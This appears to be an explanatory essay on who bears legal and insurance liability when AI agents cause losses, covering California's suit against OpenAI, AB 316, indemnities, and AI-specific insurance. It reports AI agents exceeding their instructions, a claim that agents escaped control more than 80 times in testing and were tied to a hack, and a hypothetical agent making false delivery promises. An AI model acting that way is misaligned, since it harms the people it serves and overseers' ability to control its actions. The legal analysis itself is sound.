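California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue without being a victim. On 16 November he accused OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, or interfering with rights that the public shares. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He also says that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and has admitted to losing control of its agents more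 than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

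Bonta's suit mostly seeks court orders, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000. Counting every customer who read a misleading statement could produce a vastly larger figure. The headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) makes the suit sound like a way to recover the cost of the attack, but the penalties would go to the government however the violations were counted. Bonta also asks for restitution, which returns money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained, so it would not normally cover what Hugging Face spent on investigating and repairing its systems. To recover that money, Hugging Face would probably have to sue or reach a settlement itself.

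These suits are also limited evidence of how a vendor and its client would split a loss, because OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so it can't blame a client for giving them too much access.

### California's AB 316

LASST relies on AB 316, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026 and added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under this law, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

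The section removes one excuse but does not create a new right to sue. The person suing must still prove an ordinary claim, such as negligence, and the defendant can still argue that:

- something else caused the harm
- nobody could have foreseen it
- another person or company was partly or wholly at fault.

A defendant cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, but can still argue that it tested the agent properly and could not have foreseen what the agent would do. A jury might find this just as persuasive, which is presumably why Bonta insists that the attack was foreseeable.

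*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's unpredictability should rarely help a defendant, because courts ask only whether the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm. Companies have published several accounts of agents exceeding their instructions, so anyone using an agent should expect it to do so sometimes. The argument is convincing when an agent deletes data or spends too much, but weaker for a kind of harm that no agent has yet caused.

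The section also does not solve a problem that Hawthorne raises in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, which is that even reasonable care may not remove the risk that an agent will harm an outsider. If neither the distributor nor its vendor was careless, a shop that received a false delivery date would have no negligence claim and would bear the loss.

LASST has cited the section in its complaint, but no court appears to have ruled yet on how broadly it applies. The section can stop OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted alone, but it does not prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly".

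The section's wording is broad enough to cover the model developer, an integrator that modifies an agent, and the client, but it contains no rule for how these companies should share the loss. Each can still blame the others, though the section will probably lead them to argue more about each other's conduct and less about the agent's.

### What a software indemnity covers

A client that pays an outsider will want to recover the money from the vendor, usually through an indemnity. An indemnity can be worth much more than an ordinary claim for breach because the client may not have to prove that the vendor broke the contract, and the vendor often pays legal fees as well as damages. Contracts also often set a higher cap for indemnities than for other claims, or no cap at all.

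In business software, the vendor's indemnity normally covers claims that its product infringes somebody's patent or copyright. It is sensible for the vendor to take this risk because it knows where its code came from, which the client does not, and because how the client uses the software usually makes little difference to such a claim. The vendor also wants to run the defence itself, since one successful patent claim could threaten every sale. Since 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered business customers similar protection against copyright claims over their models' output.

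An agent's broken promise to a shop is harder to fit into this pattern. The vendor still knows more about the model, but the mistake may have come from the client's stock records or instructions. Vendors also commonly exclude claims that arise from combining their product with other systems or with the client's data. That exclusion is tolerable in a patent indemnity, but it could remove nearly all the coverage from an indemnity for an agent's actions, because an agent works by combining the model with the client's data and systems.

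Integrators often indemnify their clients for injuries and property damage that their staff cause, and for infringement in the work they deliver. Such an indemnity covers the damage if a consultant knocks over a server, but probably not the loss if the consultant connects the agent to the wrong stock table.

The law firm Dorsey & Whitney advises companies buying AI agents to find out whether, and how far, the vendor will indemnify them. Companies have a growing reason to ask. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) warned that a company's own agents, while pursuing a legitimate goal, may create legal risks that nobody anticipated or authorised.

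Many subscription contracts also require the client to indemnify the vendor against claims that arise from the client's data or its use of the service. If a shop sued the distributor's vendor directly and won, the vendor might demand that the distributor cover the loss. The distributor could owe more than the vendor would if the claim went the other way, because vendors cap their own liability far more often than the client's.

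Even without an indemnity, a company that has paid an outsider may be able to recover a share from another company that was liable for the same harm. In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets a client recover from a vendor in this way, but only if the vendor was also liable to the outsider, and the contract between client and vendor can limit or exclude the right.

Employers using software like Workday's may have no right to make the vendor share the cost of a discrimination claim unless their contract provides one. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer liable for pay discrimination under federal law could not make unions contribute, even though they had agreed to the discriminatory pay. By the same reasoning, an employer that pays a rejected applicant under that law would have to rely on its contract with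 the vendor to recover any of the money. *Mobley* may therefore give rejected applicants a claim against the vendor that the employers themselves don't have.

### Following one claim back

Suppose the distributor's agent promised 2,000 heaters by Friday to each of 20 shops, although the warehouse had none. The shops turned down other sellers, and each lost $120,000 in profit. A court orders the distributor to pay them $2.4 million, and the distributor also spends $200,000 on legal costs. It now wants $2.6 million from its suppliers.

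| Where the distributor looks | What it would have to show | Most it could recover |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's indemnity | The shops alleged that the software infringed their intellectual property | Nothing |
| The integrator's indemnity | The integrator's staff injured someone or damaged property, or its work infringed intellectual property | Nothing |
| Breach of contract by the vendor | The vendor broke a promise, and the contract does not exclude this loss | $400,000 |
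| Breach of contract by the integrator | The integrator broke a promise, and the contract does not exclude this loss | $1.5 million |
| A contribution from the vendor | The vendor was itself liable to the shops | Probably nothing |

Even if the distributor proves both breaches, it bears $700,000. If the contracts exclude consequential losses and a court decides that the shops' claims are losses of that kind, the distributor bears the whole $2.6 million.

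The result could be worse if the agent made these promises in the same year as the weekend when it caused the $6 million loss on unwanted stock, because caps often apply to the total of all claims in a period. That loss would already have used up the $1.9 million available, so the distributor would bear $6.7 million of the combined $8.6 million loss.

A better indemnity would cover outsiders' claims that arise when the agent does something its instructions forbid. The distributor could tell the agent never to promise stock it has not confirmed, and the vendor would pay if the agent did so anyway. The vendor could reasonably ask for a separate cap, and for an exception where the distributor's records wrongly showed 40,000 heaters in the warehouse. The two companies could still end up arguing about the records.

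The distributor would also have to follow the indemnity's procedure. The vendor will usually require prompt notice and control of the defence, and may refuse to pay for a settlement it did not approve. If a sales manager apologises to 20 angry shops and offers them money without the vendor's approval, the distributor may lose the indemnity, even if the offer was right for the business.

### Which view these cases favour

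For the outsider's own claim, the view that the client should pay has the most support, because the client is usually the company the outsider dealt with. *Mobley* also supports making sellers pay, more strongly than most of the failed-software cases do, because it could make a vendor liable to people it has no contract with, without proof that it lied. But the case has no final judgment, and it depends on the wording of discrimination laws, whereas the CrowdStrike passengers had no such wording to rely on and got nothing.

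The contract view matters most once the client has paid the outsider, because the caps and indemnities determine how much the client gets back. Those terms can also affect outsiders. If the distributor goes bankrupt before paying the shops, the money available to them includes whatever the distributor can recover from its suppliers, which the caps limit to $1.9 million.

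## Whether insurance can carry the loss

A company that wins damages can collect only what the other side can pay. Even if the distributor defeats its vendor's liability cap, it may collect little of its $6 million from a start-up with no insurance. Each of the three views on who should pay assumes that the party it names has the money or can buy insurance.

The three views also call for different insurance. Liability insurance pays what a company owes somebody else, so the vendor needs it if makers and sellers have to pay. First-party insurance pays for a company's own losses, so the distributor needs it if users have to pay. To collect on a first-party policy, the distributor has to prove only that the policy covers this kind of loss, not that anyone was at fault.

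A vendor's liability insurance does not raise the cap on its liability. If the vendor owes the distributor $400,000, its insurer owes no more than that, even under a $10 million policy. Proving fraud may remove the cap, but it may also remove the insurance, because liability policies normally exclude deliberate wrongdoing. A start-up's client could therefore prove fraud and still collect very little.

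### Which policies could pay for the orders

Four common kinds of business insurance might apply to an AI agent's mistake. Vendors and integrators buy one of them, technology errors and omissions (tech E&O) insurance, to cover claims by their clients.

| Policy | What it usually covers | The distributor's $6 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tech E&O | A technology company's liability for mistakes in its product or service | Up to $1.9 million, if the vendor and the integrator are both liable and insured |
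| Cyber | Attacks and data breaches, and sometimes system failures | Doubtful, because nobody broke in and the system kept running |
| General liability | Outsiders' claims for injury, property damage and wrongs such as libel | Nothing |
| Crime | Theft and fraud | Nothing, unless somebody tricked the agent |

The cyber policy is the hardest to predict. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that most such policies are written for a security event, such as a break-in, but an agent can cause a loss using access its owner gave it. Some insurers may treat a costly decision by an agent working as designed as a "non-cyber event", a description that fits the distributor's weekend loss fairly well.

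Crime cover would matter if a fake merchant had fooled the agent into buying goods that did not exist. Even then, the insurer might object that the payment was voluntary because the distributor's own software sent it. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, expects a similar argument over losses like the one at the engineering firm Arup, where an employee sent criminals about $25 million after video calls with fake executives.

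Many of these policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI, which insurers call "silent AI". *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such policies hold more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells explicit cover for agents and so benefits if companies distrust their existing policies. But the silence is still a problem for a client, which may have to sue its insurer to find out whether it is covered.

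### Travelers v. Blackbaud

Insurance can also change who sues the vendor. In 2020 a hacker stole donors' personal data from Blackbaud, which supplies software to schools and charities. Blackbaud first told its clients they did not need to do anything. The clients paid for their own investigations, lawyers and notices to donors, and claimed the cost from their insurers.

The insurers then sued Blackbaud by subrogation, which lets an insurer that has paid a claim take over its client's rights against whoever caused the loss. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America v. Blackbaud, Inc* (2026), Travelers had paid over $1.5 million and the other insurers over $600,000 to a total of 97 clients. That averages about $22,000 each, too little for most clients to sue over.

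A lower court dismissed the case twice, partly because the insurers had not set out each client's claim separately. The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal on 13 February 2026. All 97 clients had signed the same contract, alleged the same breaches and incurred similar costs, so the insurers could plead the claims together. A vendor that sells an AI agent to 500 clients on standard terms could face a similar combined lawsuit.

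The judges did not decide whether Blackbaud broke its contracts, and they left it free to rely later on any contractual limits on damages. The insurers had not appealed the dismissal of their negligence claims, so their case depends on the contract terms their clients accepted.

If the distributor had a policy that paid its whole $6 million loss, its insurer could recover at most $1.9 million from the vendor and the integrator. The insurer would try to recover the other $4.1 million through premiums, so companies that use agents would end up paying for the caps. In Gross (2026), *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery*, the lawyer Emily Garrison expects insurers to examine clients' supplier contracts more closely before selling them a policy. A low cap could then cost the distributor money every year, even if its agent never makes a serious mistake.

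### Southwest v. Liberty

Southwest Airlines had the kind of insurance that comes closest to helping the distributor. Its computers failed in July 2016, disrupting flights for three days and affecting about 475,000 customers. Its cyber policy covered losses incurred "solely as a result of a System Failure", whether or not a hacker caused the failure. The airline claimed more than $77 million, according to *No Coverage for Consequential Losses Stemming from Computer System Failure*.

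Southwest had bought the insurance in layers from several companies. The insurers of the first four layers paid $50 million. Liberty, which had sold the next $10 million of coverage, refused to pay. It argued that much of what Southwest had spent to placate customers, such as refunds, vouchers and loyalty points, was not a covered loss, so the covered losses had never reached $50 million.

In 2022 a federal judge agreed with Liberty, calling those costs consequential and indirect. The Fifth Circuit reversed that ruling in January 2024 in *Southwest Airlines Company v. Liberty Insurance Underwriters, Incorporated*. The policy covered costs that Southwest would not have incurred "but for" the interruption, and the appeals judges thought the disputed costs met that lenient test.

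On 27 January 2026 the trial court ruled that "but for" means "except for", and let Southwest's claim that Liberty had acted in bad faith continue. The title of Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win* (2026) slightly overstates the result, because the court was accepting a magistrate judge's recommendation, *Southwest Airlines Co. v. Liberty Insurance Underwriters Inc* (2025), which expressly left open whether the policy covered any of the disputed costs. Liberty can still argue that the failure was not the sole cause of those costs. More than nine years after the failure, no court had ordered Liberty to pay.

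The distributor would have a weaker case than Southwest under the same policy, because Southwest's computers failed, whereas the distributor's agent placed orders all weekend without a technical fault. The distributor would also have trouble satisfying the "solely" requirement, since the duplicate records and the staff who had stopped reviewing orders contributed to the loss.

### The AI exclusions of 2026

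Insurers have begun to end the silence, often by refusing cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms that most American general liability insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, listed in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes libel.
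- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from separate policies for products and completed work.

CG 35 08, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), is worded broadly. It excludes harm "arising out of" any system that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses". An agent built on a language model has that ability even when it is directing forklifts. If a forklift hit a visiting driver, an insurer using CG 40 47 could refuse the claim.

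These forms do not affect cover for the distributor's unwanted stock, because general liability insurance would not have paid for it anyway. A broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley matters more. It covers "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", and Berkley wrote a version for errors and omissions (E&O) policies. If the vendor's E&O policy contained that clause, the vendor would have almost no cover for the product it sells.

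It is less clear how many policies contain such clauses. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells replacement cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO forms immediately. But in August 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quoted a lawyer who said insurers were still filing for permission to use them, probably as a step toward adopting them. Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved over 80% of AI exclusion forms, but approval does not show how often insurers add them to policies. Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their wording instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal.

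The exclusions could also help vendors in England defend their liability caps. ICL's insurance weighed against enforcing its cap, but a vendor that several insurers had refused to cover would have a much better argument for keeping its own.

### Policies written for AI

Other insurers sell the cover that these clauses remove. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) catalogue 26 insurance products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They rely mainly on what insurers say in public, and warn that the policies themselves may cover less. The table also relies mainly on public statements, so it may overstate the cover too.

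| Provider | What it advertises | Limit and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Liability for failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million, tied to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1 |
| Armilla | Liability for AI errors, such as invented facts | Up to $25 million |
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Backing for a supplier's guarantee of how well its AI performs | The supplier must give its customers a guarantee |
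| Testudo | Outsiders' claims over the output of generative AI | No intrusive audit, but at launch it would not insure AI developers or vendors |

AIUC-1 is the most demanding of these conditions. It requires an agent to reach set scores in quarterly tests and to have particular safeguards, such as filters that check an answer against its sources. A start-up called Harbor plans to go further by monitoring all of a client's agents, blocking bad actions before they happen and insuring the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor has not yet shown that it can recognise a bad order in time.

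None of the four products in the table clearly pays for the distributor's stock. Testudo's policy could cover the 20 shops that lost $2.4 million over the promised heaters, because they are outsiders. AIUC and Armilla also sell liability cover, so a policy held by the vendor would pay only what the vendor owed. A guarantee backed by Munich Re that 99% of orders will be correct might not pay either, because a few very large wrong orders could still leave 99% of orders correct.

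### Whether insurers can set the standards

Supporters of specialist cover hope that it will prevent losses as well as pay for them. Suppose an insurer sells the distributor a first-party policy for one and a half times the expected annual loss. If the distributor has a 1% chance each year of losing $6 million, the premium is $90,000. A $300,000 daily spending limit would cut the worst weekend's loss to $400,000 and the premium to $6,000. Saving $84,000 a year would give the distributor a reason to set the limit, even without a court ruling that the limit was reasonable.

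In 1894, property insurers worried about electrical fires helped found Underwriters Laboratories, which tested equipment and certified what passed. Its mark became an informal test of whether a product was insurable, and building codes later adopted some of its standards. Trout and colleagues think insurers could do the same for AI agents because an insurer, unlike an ordinary auditor, has to pay for the damage if it approves a dangerous product.

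That reasoning is weaker for some of the companies now selling the cover. AIUC, Armilla and Testudo are managing general agents, which design and sell policies but generally rely on other insurers to pay the claims. AIUC also wrote the standard its customers must meet. If that standard is too lenient, other insurers may bear much of the cost.

The larger difficulty is that insurers lack loss data. If an insurer covered 100 distributors for a year and none made a claim, it still couldn't rule out, with 95% confidence, that each had an almost 3% chance of a claim per year. At that rate, losses would average nearly $180,000 per client per year, about twice the $90,000 premium. By the time the insurer had several more years of claims data, vendors would have replaced the models several times.

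Trout and colleagues accept that claims records will lag behind the technology, and propose using test results to help set premiums. This is sensible for mistakes that a test can reproduce. But a test on clean stock records would have missed the distributor's duplicates, and a test score does not show how much a failure will cost. The insurer would learn more from the agent's permissions, because a spending limit restricts the loss even if the insurer has badly misjudged the agent.

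### One fault, many claims

Insurance works best when clients' losses come at different times. If 500 distributors each have an independent 1% chance of the bad weekend in any year, then in about 998 years out of 1,000 no more than 12 of them will have one, and $72 million will cover the year's claims.

If the 1% is instead the chance that a faulty model update hits all 500 at once, the average yearly cost is the same, but the insurer owes $3 billion in a year when that happens. It would have to hold far more money in reserve or buy protection from other insurers, and charge its clients for either.

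The second case is a reasonable worry because three companies supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. But they also point out that each company runs several families of models and that most application developers keep a backup with another supplier. A backup helps when a model stops responding, but it helps much less when the model keeps running and makes a mistake, such as ordering too much soup, because nobody knows to switch.

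Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers losses spread across many insurers' clients in this way. For the largest disasters, Trout and colleagues suggest government support, as the United States provided for terrorism insurance after the September 2001 attacks. For ordinary policies, they recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the models.

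Such an exclusion would protect the insurer from the $3 billion weekend, but it could also defeat a single client's claim. The distributor's vendor had changed the model shortly before the orders went wrong. If the logs showed that a fault in the new model caused the bad orders, the distributor could use them to help prove its case against the vendor, but the insurer could cite them as a reason not to pay.
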